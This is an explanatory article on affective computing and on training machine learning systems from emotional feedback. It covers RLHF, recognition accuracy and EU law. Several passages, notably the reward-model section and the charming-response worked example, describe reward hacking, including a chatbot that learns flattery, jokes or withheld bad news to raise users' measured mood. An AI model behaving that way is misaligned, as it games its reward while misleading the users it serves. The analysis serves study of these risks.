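# Affective Computing and Learning from Emotional Feedback in Machine Learning

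## What affective signals are and how they differ from standard reward models

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that studies how machines can detect, respond to, imitate or change human emotion. Some researchers in the field, and more recently people who build chatbots, also train machine learning systems on emotional feedback. For example, a robot adjusts its behaviour to the facial expressions of the person watching it, or a chatbot learns to write replies that draw heart emojis from its users. Most systems that learn from people instead use evaluations that people give deliberately. Emotional feedback is easier to gather, and it comes from the people the system serves. It is still unclear whether training on this feedback makes the interaction better for them, and whether it pulls the system away from its intended objective, meaning what the designers want it to achieve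 as distinct from the signal they train it on.

Psychologists use "affect" as a collective term for emotion, mood and feeling. An affective signal is any measurable sign of a person's affect, such as a facial movement, a tone of voice, a brain response, an emoji or angry wording.

### Origins of affective computing

The term "affective computing" dates from a 1995 MIT Media Laboratory technical report, *Affective Computing*, in which Rosalind Picard described computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". In her book of the same title, Picard (1997) changed "influences" to "deliberately influences". She proposed that computers should recognise emotions, express them and in some cases "have" them (the quotation marks are hers). Part of her argument was neurological. Patients with frontal-lobe damage who feel less than other people also make worse decisions and spend far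 too long on choices that others make easily, so she thought it a mistake to treat emotion as the enemy of reasoning.

The rest of Picard's argument concerned interaction between people and computers. She imagined a computer piano teacher that monitors the pupil's face as well as the playing. If the pupil plays well and looks pleased, the program sets harder exercises. If the pupil makes many errors and looks frustrated, it slows down and offers encouragement. Distress without errors is harder to interpret, because the piece might be a moving requiem or a key might be stuck.

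Picard distinguished a person's emotional state from the emotional experience (what the person consciously perceives of that state) and the expression (what the person reveals, willingly or not). Other people and machines can observe only the expression, so by "recognizing emotions" she meant measuring behaviour that probably accompanies a given emotion. In *Affective Computing for HCI*, a conference paper on human-computer interaction, Picard (1999) also accepted that some machines are useful as rigid tools and don't need to deal with emotion.

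### Valence and arousal

A program needs a way to represent emotions. *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation*, a scoping review, finds two models in common use. The discrete model sorts emotions into a few categories, such as the psychologist Paul Ekman's happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The dimensional model places them on axes, usually valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains the psychologist James Russell's 1980 circumplex model, in which every mood or emotion is a combination of the two. Excitement is pleasant and activated, relaxation is pleasant and calm, and distress is unpleasant and activated.

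The two-dimensional map puts fear and anger in the same unpleasant, activated quadrant, although a user angry at a chatbot and a user frightened by a diagnosis need different replies. Picard mentioned that theorists often add a third dimension, called control or attention, to capture where the emotion comes from.

Russell later built a wider theory on these two axes in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (2003), which calls the momentary blend of valence and arousal "core affect". A person always has some core affect, just as they always have a felt body temperature, and by itself it is not about anything. It becomes anger at someone or delight in something only when the person attributes it to a cause, and people make that attribution without direct access to the real causes. Russell cites an experiment in which the same subliminally induced feeling was experienced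 as a mood in some circumstances and as a liking for a drink in others. If people misattribute their own feelings this easily, a camera recording provides no better information about the cause.

### Reinforcement learning in a small example

Feedback from people, emotional or otherwise, is usually turned into a number for use in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries actions and shifts towards the ones that earned more reward. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this kind of learning with a toy taxi game, built to study learning from facial reactions. A vehicle moves over a grid, gaining 6 points for picking up a passenger, losing 1 for hitting a roadblock, losing 5 for hitting a parked car and otherwise getting 0.

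Those points are the reward, the number that training tries to make as large as possible. The policy is the rule by which the vehicle chooses: for every situation on the grid, it gives each possible move a probability. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and its value can change the best policy. Suppose a passenger waits two squares ahead, with a roadblock on the square between. Driving straight on gives rewards of −1 and then +6, while the detour takes four moves and gives +6 only on the last. With γ = 0.95, the straight route returns −1 + 0.95 × 6 = 4.70 and the detour returns 0.95³ × 6 = 5.14, so the best policy takes the detour. With γ = 0.8, the returns are 3.80 and 3.07, so the best policy drives through the roadblock.

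Discounting matters for emotional feedback because people's feelings about an action change with time. A user may enjoy a chatbot's joke immediately but appreciate its good advice a month later, when no sensor is recording their reaction.

In the taxi game, the programmers specified the points. Nobody can write such a list for a helpful answer or a considerate robot, so the reward has to come from people's feedback. People can give explicit feedback, which is a deliberate evaluation such as a button press or a rating, or the system can infer the reward from implicit feedback, which is behaviour not meant as an evaluation.

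### The standard reward model

The established method for training language models on human preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses explicit feedback. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, which predicts how people would evaluate an output. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

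To collect the preferences, developers show annotators a prompt and two candidate answers. The annotators, often paid workers with written guidelines on what makes an answer good, pick the better one. Each such choice is a preference label. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score r, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

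P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two answers have equal scores, annotators are predicted to be equally likely to choose either. A 1-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a 2-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so the correction is stronger in the second case.

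The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes no probabilities, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, cautions that the score represents whatever the annotators were attending to in the answers they happened to see, and that using the formula does not imply that human values are a single number. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a single score can represent only transitive preferences. If annotators as a group prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no assignment of scores fits their preferences.

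In the last step the developers look for the policy π that maximises, on average over prompts and answers,

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes it. Here x is the prompt, y the answer and π_ref a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the reference, and β sets the price of drifting. Take a prompt with two possible answers that score 3 and 1, and a starting model that gives them 40% and 60%. Its average reward is 1.8. Moving to 80% and 20% raises the average to 2.6, a gain of 0.8, at a divergence of 0.33. With β = 1 the move pays. With β = 3 it costs 1.0, more than it gains, and the best available policy stops at about 56% for the better answer.

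The penalty exists because the reward is, as Lambert puts it, at best a proxy. The scores are extrapolations for answers far from those that annotators compared. Optimizing a policy for these scores can lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but the policy doesn't achieve the intended objective.

Developers have since moved beyond this plain version. Direct preference optimization, for instance, fits the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and some developers get their labels from another AI model. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Human preference is still the usual standard for style and tone, which a program can't check, and emotional feedback is an alternative to preference labels for these same qualities.

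### The chain from an event to a reward

An affective signal reaches the training algorithm through more steps than an annotator's choice, which goes almost directly into the training data. A person appraises an event against what they want, has a feeling, and expresses some or all of it. A sensor or text classifier then registers the expression, and the designers' software converts the reading into a reward. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan, and the chatbot correctly replies that the money will run out in four months. The user sees this as bad news, feels upset, and types "ok, thanks", which a classifier marks as mildly positive. The good reply gets a positive reward only because the classifier failed to detect the user's feeling, which was itself a poor measure of the reply's quality.

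The person may be reacting to something other than the system. Cui and colleagues note that people's surroundings contain much besides the robot and its task. Russell's longer list of influences on core affect includes hormones, the time of day, the accumulated stress of a working week, and infrasound, which nobody consciously hears.

People appraise an event by their own goals and by what they can see of it, so a confident wrong answer can please a user who cannot tell that it is wrong. Drawing on earlier studies, Picard observed in 1995 that the same event affects different people differently, and the same person differently on different days. She added that some feelings arise without any appraisal, in which case the signal contains no judgement to recover.

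How a person feels after a reply depends partly on the mood they were already in. Picard describes experiments in which people wrote down words they heard, and sad listeners tended to write "banned" where happier ones wrote "band". People in a bad mood also rate bad events as more likely. Two users with the same opinion of a reply can therefore feel differently after it.

Facial expressions do not always show what people feel. Ekman found that social "display rules" govern what people may show and when. Some people, for example, would think it improper to look disgusted in a laboratory. Deliberate and spontaneous smiles also use separate routes in the nervous system. Picard's report describes patients with paralysis on one side who produce half a smile on request but a full one at a good joke. Cui and colleagues note that a smile could mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration,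 and cite work that treats facial expressions partly as tools for influencing other people.

Heart rate rises with fear but also with climbing stairs, so a high sensor reading doesn't by itself indicate fear. Many spontaneous facial expressions last under half a second, and a vision system trained on actors' exaggerated expressions can miss them.

To turn an emotional signal into a reward, someone has to decide what number a frown is worth and which action should receive it. Using valence directly as the reward, because it already runs from bad to good, can be wrong even when every earlier step has worked. Picard described a piano-teaching system that tries to maximise pleasure and interest and to minimise distress. On the same page, she wrote that learning passes through confusion, frustration and anxiety before the moment of insight. A program that took her formula literally as its reward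 could raise its score by never assigning a difficult piece.

Random errors at these steps do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five transitions from event to reward has an independent 10% chance of reversing the sign of the evaluation. The reward then has the right sign about 66% of the time. That is poor for a single reaction but quite usable over thousands, because random errors average out. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) offers some support. Its robots learned from feedback decoded from the brain signals of 12 people and performed nearly as well as robots trained with a dense reward, one that scores progress throughout the task. This held even for people whose signals the decoder read less accurately. More data doesn't correct systematic errors, so if users habitually smile out of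 politeness, or if accurate bad news reliably upsets them, the system will keep learning the wrong lesson.

### Six points of comparison

| | Preference label | Affective signal |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | An annotator, sometimes another AI model | The user, or someone watching |
| Intended as an evaluation | Yes | Usually not |
| What it is about | Two given answers to one prompt | Unstated, possibly nothing the system did |
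| Timing | After reading both answers, usually outside real use | During the interaction, with a variable delay |
| Scale | Comparative | Absolute, around a personal baseline |
| Can the system act on the giver | Hardly | Yes, with every output |

Annotators are poor substitutes for users. They judge requests they did not make, follow a company's guidelines, and have nothing at stake in the answer. They also disagree often enough that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) devotes a section of its RLHF chapter to annotator disagreement and ambiguous preferences. A user's reaction comes from the person who has a stake in the answer. But a system that learns from reactions learns most from people who show their feelings, and a mapping from faces to rewards may fit some groups worse than others. Cui and colleagues suggest fitting the mapping to each individual as one safeguard.

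Affective signals vary in how intentional they are. Picard, in *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion*, distinguishes self-report, where users tell the machine what they feel, from expression that a sensor picks up while they are busy with something else. A heart emoji under a chatbot's message falls between the two, because the user chose to send it but seldom to teach the model. Someone giving a deliberate evaluation can stop, check a fact and overrule a first impression. But *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes high-quality preference data at scale as expensive and slow to collect, whereas reacting takes no effort. Cui and colleagues favour implicit feedback, but they expect it to carry less information per minute than explicit teaching and see it as a complement.

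Perhaps the plainest advantage of a preference label over an affective signal is that it is clear what the label refers to. *Designing for Affective Interactions*, another paper from the MIT group, states that before a machine can adapt to emotional feedback, someone must connect the user's reaction with a specific thing the machine did. Machine learning researchers call this credit assignment. A preference label is already tied to the answers being compared, but it does not show which property of the answer decided the choice. Annotators may have picked the longer answer rather than the truer one, and length bias is a familiar result of RLHF. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, a model may learn format and refusal from the labels but little about subtle truthfulness.

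Timing makes credit assignment harder. A reaction can lag behind the event by a varying interval, and sometimes it comes before the event, as when the observer sees the taxi heading for the parked car. Labels can become outdated, because developers often gather them once, before training, and they reflect the requests and standards of that time. Some developers collect new labels as the model changes, which narrows the gap but costs more. Reactions, by contrast, keep coming for as long as people use the system.

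A preference label ranks one answer above another, whereas a smile is a reaction to a single answer, and cheerful people smile even at mediocre ones. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) turns these absolute reactions back into comparisons. The dialogue system generates several replies from the same point in a conversation, a user simulator (a language model that plays the user and reports that user's emotion) responds to each, and the training procedure scores each reply relative to the others. If every reply leaves the simulated user pleased, none earns any credit. This corrects for a user's general cheerfulness, but it requires separate reactions to several replies from the same point in the conversation, and a real person who has heard the first reply can't react to the second as if they hadn't.

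Affective rewards differ most from standard reward models in how much the system can influence the source of the signal. In the basic form of RLHF, the labels already exist when optimisation starts, so the policy can and does exploit mistakes in the reward model, but it cannot improve the annotators' mood. This protection is partial where annotators keep labelling new outputs, because a persuasive answer can sway them. With an affective reward, the system's outputs can change the same feelings that are used to measure its performance. A chatbot can please a user by solving the problem, but also by flattering, joking or leaving out bad news. Russell calls the human version of this affect regulation, meaning action aimed directly at changing core affect without reference to its Object, the thing the feeling is about. An affective reward reinforces regulating the user's mood just as it reinforces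 doing the work, and the reward value doesn't distinguish between them. Even a perfect sensor would leave this incentive in place, so comparisons of accuracy between sensors and annotators are less important than they look.

### Three uses of affect

Projects that involve affect can use it in quite different places, and the incentive just described does not arise in all of them.

In some systems, affect is the training reward. Examples include the robots that learned from brain signals and chatbots that developers trained on users' heart emojis. The whole chain applies to these systems, and a mistake in it permanently changes their behavior.

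In other systems, affect is an input, and the policy that responds to it stays fixed. The piano teacher could work this way, following rules its programmers wrote in advance. In a more current example, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) puts questions to a language model whose parameters do not change, and adds one of six emotional framings to the prompt. A small separate policy learns which framing to choose for each question, and its reward is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not. The emotional framing affects the answer, but the reward does not measure anyone's pleasure. A fixed system can still misread a user or respond badly, but it cannot drift towards whatever makes people smile, because their reactions do not change its policy.

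A third group of projects takes the affect from a simulated user. The dialogue study mentioned above maps the simulator's reported emotion to +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative, and trains on the result. This is formally a training reward like any other, but it comes from one language model's prediction of how a person would feel. No sensor records a real person's face, and unrelated influences on mood, such as poor sleep, are absent. The reward can be no better than the model's prediction.

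One related kind of work falls outside all three. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), a classifier scores the emotion in a language model's own text, and the score serves as the reward. The experiment tests training algorithms and can teach a model to write joyfully or sadly. No real or simulated person reacts to the text, so the reward contains no feedback about how anyone received it.

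## Choosing and measuring an emotional signal

A designer who wants a system to learn from people's feelings must first decide which outward sign of those feelings to record. The usual options are facial expressions, the voice, bodily responses such as sweating, the wording of messages, and emoji reactions.

| Signal | Availability | Delay | Intrusiveness | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
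| Face | While a camera has a clear view | Under a second to a few seconds | High: continuous filming, sometimes of bystanders | Mainly valence, often mixed with politeness |
| Voice | Only while the person speaks | Until the next utterance | High: a microphone also records what people say | Arousal and, with help from the words, valence |
| Physiology | Only with a sensor on the body | One to three seconds for sweating, longer for heart rate | High: body contact, health-related data | Arousal, but little about valence |
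| Text sentiment | Every typed message | Until the next message | Low: the system already receives the text | Valence of the wording, whatever it refers to |
| Emoji reaction | Only when the user chooses to react | Seconds, or it never comes | Low | A coarse verdict on one message |

Designers often choose a signal based on which ones are available, before they consider accuracy. A text chatbot already receives its users' messages, whereas a camera requires the user's permission, enough light and a face turned towards it. Electrodes on the scalp can detect the brain's response to an error within a fraction of a second, but few people would wear them to use a chatbot.

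Signals that are easy to collect also have weaknesses. If a user writes that her dog has died, a sentiment classifier will mark the message as negative, however kind the chatbot's last reply was. An emoji reaction is attached to a particular message, which solves much of the credit assignment problem, but it comes only from users who choose to react.

Most face-reading software first detects which muscles have moved, using the Facial Action Coding System, which divides expressions into 46 "action units". It then translates combinations of units into emotions, such as raised inner brows, lowered brows and pulled-down lip corners into sadness. According to *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, most tools use only some of the units. Version 8 of FaceReader, a widely used program, detects 20 of the 46. A system that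 only needs a reward can skip the second step. For example, Cui and colleagues trained a network to estimate reward from muscle and head movements without naming any emotion.

In speech, the words and the sound carry partly different information. *MATER* (Jon, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a recogniser built for a competition on natural podcast speech, where listeners had rated each segment for valence and arousal. The organisers scored predictions by how closely they matched the ratings, with 1 for a perfect match. A baseline that used only the sound scored 0.64 for valence and 0.62 for arousal. Adding a transcript raised the valence score to 0.69 but did not improve the arousal score.

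### Recognition accuracy

Software recognizes acted expressions much better than spontaneous ones. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight products on 937 short videos. About half showed people portraying one of six emotions on instruction, and the rest showed students reacting to film and television scenes. Fourteen human observers picked the expected emotion 72% of the time, while the products ranged from 48% to 62%. The two best products came close to the observers on the acted videos, but most products did worse on the spontaneous ones.

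Subtle expressions are also harder to recognise. In an earlier experiment that Dupré and colleagues cite, a classifier recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people's recognition rate fell only from 88% to 79%. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* found recognition rates between 34% and 83% depending on the database. Observers recognised posed expressions more easily but found them less natural. High scores on acted material are therefore weak evidence of how well a system will recognise the emotions of a user sitting quietly in front of a screen. In *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices*, for instance, a method using a phone's face sensor reached 68.3% and beat all three human raters, who averaged 58.9%, but the people in the recordings had been told to display emotions.

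Researchers now often test multimodal language models, which accept images, sound or video as well as text, instead of dedicated face software. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 20 such models 11,072 face images and a fixed list of emotions to choose from. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.55%, compared with about 13% for guessing. Eleven of the 20 scored above 80% on happiness, but hardly any could identify contempt. GPT-5 scored only 23%, mostly because it labeled blurry faces neutral. If a model like that supplied the reward, it would rarely mistake a frown for a smile, but it would miss most reactions.

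Recognizing emotion in video is harder. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 6,500 clips and eight kinds of task, some with fine-grained emotions or several correct answers. The best model scored 39.3%, and a much smaller model given only the audio came within about a point of it. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,000 clips, most of them with the face blurred, the sound removed, or both. The best model had an overall F1 of 46.6 out of 100, a score that combines how many instances of an emotion a model finds with how often it is right when it names that emotion. When facial detail was missing, removing the sound as well cut that model's score from 49.8 to 37.3, so a second signal compensates for a poor view of the face.

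Other evaluations used different tasks and found somewhat higher scores. In *E³mo-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.5% at judging the emotion that material evokes in viewers and 53.3% at judging the emotion that people in it express. In *EmoS* (2026), Gemini 3 scored 61.1% on 800 samples with high-confidence labels, and a version of the open model Qwen 3 with extra training on the task scored 70.3%. These models were released by early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

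Scores are lower on natural speech than on still faces. Jon and colleagues came fourth in the podcast competition with an F1 of 41.0 across eight emotions, against 32.9 for the baseline. Their test set held equal numbers of each emotion, so guessing would be right one time in eight. In *VoxEmo* (2026), two general speech models with no extra training did worse than dedicated recognisers on all 30 datasets that allowed a comparison. *VocalAffectBench* (2026) is a newer voice test, but it uses performed English speech in a General American accent, and its designers warn that this limits conclusions about spontaneous conversation.

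Some of these results depend heavily on how the researchers prompted the model. In *VoxEmo*, rewording the prompt changed one model's score by more than 20 points on 11 of 35 datasets. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated on 40 emotions. The benchmark's designers had concluded that general vision-language models did little better than guessing. But one of their prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected only three had to add 22 others.

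Hallmen and colleagues instead asked one yes/no question per emotion and recorded the probability the model assigned to "yes". Their agreement statistic is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On the five emotions where the experts agreed most, agreement between two experts was 0.468. Eleven models averaged 0.425 when they wrote out their ratings and 0.553 when the researchers used the probabilities. Using the probabilities thus raised the models' average above expert agreement without any training, but the improvement was small and inconsistent on photographs of real people posing.

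Their study also shows that the standard of correctness can be weak. Across all 40 emotions, agreement among the experts was only 0.20. The portraits were AI-generated, so there were no real feelings to check the experts' judgments against. A high score on this benchmark means that a model's judgments of faces match those of experts.

Designers of a reward also need to know which kinds of error a recogniser tends to make. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* compared three models with human observers on video of gestures. People correctly classified about 76% of positive gestures and 77% of negative ones. One model correctly classified 85% of the positive gestures but 59% of the negative ones. A reward based on that model would miss displeasure more often than pleasure.

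### The dispute over expression and emotion

Perfect agreement with observers would not establish that an expression shows what the person feels. Basic emotion theory, which Silvan Tomkins proposed and Ekman developed, holds that expressions do show feelings, because a small number of emotions each have a distinctive expression that is innate and universal. Dupré and colleagues point out that most commercial software builds in this theory by sorting every face into the six basic emotions. They contrast it with the view that expressions are social tools, which vary with culture, situation and individual.

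In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed evidence on how reliably an emotion produces its expected expression, whether the expression is specific to that emotion, and whether the link generalises across cultures and situations. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they also express anger in many other ways and scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer a person's emotion from a facial configuration alone.

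Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) replied in the same journal issue with *Mapping the Passions*. They accepted that six emotions with six fixed faces are a poor model, but denied that its failure counts against expression in general. They argued that people have dozens of distinguishable emotional states and express them through combinations of face, body and voice, which tests of six still faces cannot capture. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions went with particular kinds of occasion, such as weddings or sporting contests, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 world regions.

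That finding is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. But it concerns when expressions occur, and the researchers had no record of what the people in the videos felt. A smile at a wedding may come from joy or good manners. The low agreement that Hallmen and colleagues report is also a problem for anyone who hopes to read dozens of emotions from a face. Cowen and his co-authors could fairly reply, though, that still portraits leave out movement, voice and situation.

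Much of the dispute matters less for machine learning, because a system can learn from reactions without distinguishing amusement from relief, as long as the signal is more positive on average after good actions than after bad ones. Barrett and colleagues accept that such statistical links exist, but they deny that the links are strong enough to judge one person at one moment, or stable enough to carry over from one situation to another. The second objection is more serious for a reward, because designers usually calibrate a recogniser in one setting and use it in another.

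*Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* reports that spontaneous and deliberate smiles differ in timing and in the activity of the muscles around the eyes, so a system might do well by counting only the spontaneous ones.

Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) found that real frustration can look different from acted frustration in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*. They first asked participants to act frustrated, and in 90% of cases they did not smile. They then caused real frustration with a long online form that deleted the entries when participants pressed "submit". This time participants smiled in 90% of cases, even though they reported considerable frustration. For comparison, they also induced delight with a video of a baby.

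The two kinds of smile looked much alike in still images, but delighted smiles tended to build up gradually, whereas frustrated ones appeared and faded quickly. Human judges who watched the clips did worse than chance at identifying the frustrated smiles. A classifier that used the timing told the two kinds apart with 92% accuracy, but this was a small laboratory study with only two possible answers, so the figure is not a reliable guide to accuracy with a webcam at home. A program that used smiles in single frames as a reward would have scored the broken form as a success. A recogniser trained on acted frustration would not have learned that frustrated people smile.

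*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) points to the same gap between appearance and feeling. In it, a vision-language model described the emotions of people who were exchanging objects with a robot. Its descriptions had a similarity of 0.860 to those of human observers, but only 0.693 to what participants in a second study said they had felt. Part of the difference may come from memory, because participants reported their feelings after the exchange. Still, the model had only the visual cues that observers have, so its closer match to their descriptions is unsurprising.

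### When the error depends on the system's own behaviour

The accuracy figures above raise the practical question of how much error a learning system can tolerate. Suppose a chatbot can give response A, which helps 90% of users, or response B, which helps 60%. A recogniser marks each user's reaction as positive or negative, and it is right 75% of the time about whether the response helped, both for users it helped and for those it did not. The share of positive readings is then

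A: 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 70%

B: 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 55%

The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 15, but A is still ahead. The system now needs about five and a half times as many reactions to establish the difference with the same confidence. A would stay ahead even with a much worse recogniser, provided that it was right more than half the time.

A constant bias towards positive readings does little more harm. The gesture model was right on 85% of positive cases and 59% of negative ones, so at worst it read the other 41% of negative cases as positive. If it also read 85% of the users the chatbot helped and 41% of those it did not help as positive, it would read A as positive in 81% of cases and B in 67%, which still puts A ahead.

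Now suppose that B is charming. It opens with a compliment and ends with a joke, so the recogniser reads 85% of the users it helped as positive, and also 70% of those it did not help. For A, nothing has changed. B's score becomes

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 79%

and B beats A, although it helps far fewer people. With these numbers, B takes the lead once the recogniser reads about 48% of its unhelped users as positive.

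An accuracy test would probably not reveal this. On an equal mix of reactions to A and B, the recogniser's accuracy would drop from 75% to 69%, which is unremarkable. The recogniser may also have read everyone's feelings correctly, since users whom B failed to help may have enjoyed the joke.

Measurement error that depends on the system's own behaviour is worse than random error of the same size. Random error doesn't consistently favour any particular kind of response, so training can't reinforce one because of it. But if charm inflates the measured emotion, more charming responses earn more reward, and reinforcement learning will strengthen whatever behaviour makes them charming.

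### What designers may collect

A measurement can work even if people haven't agreed to it. The European Union regulates emotion measurement most directly, through the AI Act. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and education institutions. The law firm Wiggin notes an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

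The justification in Recital 44 of the Act draws on the scientific dispute, listing the same three problems with emotion recognition that Barrett and colleagues identified: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability.

The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices on 4 February 2025. Under these guidelines the exception is narrow, and an employer may not monitor staff for general stress or burnout on health grounds. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so an airline may use a system that detects tired pilots. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, another law firm's summary, gives the example of a call centre, which may not track its employees' anger by webcam or voice. The ban does not stop it from analysing its customers' voices. Emotion detection in an online language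 course is also outside the ban. Picard's piano teacher could therefore monitor a pupil's face at home, but a music school could not use it to infer the pupil's frustration.

Article 3 of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This covers faces, voices and heart rate but not what a person writes, so the guidelines place sentiment analysis of written text outside the ban. Emoji reactions should be outside it for the same reason. However, HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* mentions keystrokes, which capture how a person types, among the data that the guidelines cover.

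The law is somewhat uncertain here, because Article 5(1)(f) refers to systems that infer emotions and doesn't contain the word "biometric". The Commission infers the biometric limit from the definition and the recital. A Commission official told reporters that the guidelines "are not legally binding" (BusinessWorld, *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*), so a court could take a stricter view of an employer who scores the mood of staff messages.

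A robot that converts facial movements directly into a reward is another unclear case. Recital 18 excludes the detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The robot never outputs the word "happy", but its designers chose smiles as the signal because they think smiles reflect how the person feels.

Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is generally lawful with conditions. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required anyone who deploys such a system to inform the people exposed to it, except in some law enforcement uses. The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to start on the same date, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review,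 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as emotion recognition, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies. It requires a legal basis, such as consent, for processing any data about an identifiable person, whether text or video. Consent is difficult to get from everyone a camera may record, and employees can hardly refuse their employer freely.

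Telling people that a machine will learn from their reactions can also change those reactions. Cui and colleagues told participants that the researchers were recording their reactions, but explained only afterwards that a machine would learn from them, so that participants would not deliberately signal to it. A company that deploys emotion recognition in Europe has to tell the people concerned, and users who know that their smiles train the product may start or stop smiling on purpose.

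## Teaching robots and game agents from facial reactions

Researchers taught machines with button presses before they tried facial expressions, and most face-based systems reuse the earlier methods. A button press is explicit feedback that is clearly positive or negative, and the trainer intends it for the learner. The designer still has to work out which action the press was about and whether to treat it as a reward to accumulate or as a comment on the action, and both problems are harder with faces.

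### Learning from button presses

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method for training an agent, meaning any program or robot that chooses actions. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent gets no other reward. It builds a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in situation s, and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval.

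When the trainer presses a key to give feedback h, the error is h − Ĥ(s, a), and the program adjusts the model so that its next prediction in a similar situation is closer to h. If the trainer presses nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. A camera, however, records an expression at every moment, so the designer has to decide which expressions count as feedback.

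Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two games that differ in speed. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a trainer's key press clearly referred to the latest placement. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer reacted, it had taken several more actions.

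Their solution to this credit assignment problem was to divide each key press among the recent actions, according to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. If f is the probability density of the trainer's delay, and an action lasted from t₁ to t₂ seconds before the press, then

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

The credits add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone spread f evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, assuming that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The action before it gets 0.25, because it covers 0.10 of the window's 0.40 seconds, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The program then corrects its prediction for this weighted mixture of actions.

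Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games when the researchers ran it. Other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. For the first five episodes of Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better than a version of Sarsa tuned for longer training, but Sarsa then caught up. Human feedback sped up early learning but did not improve the agents' final performance.

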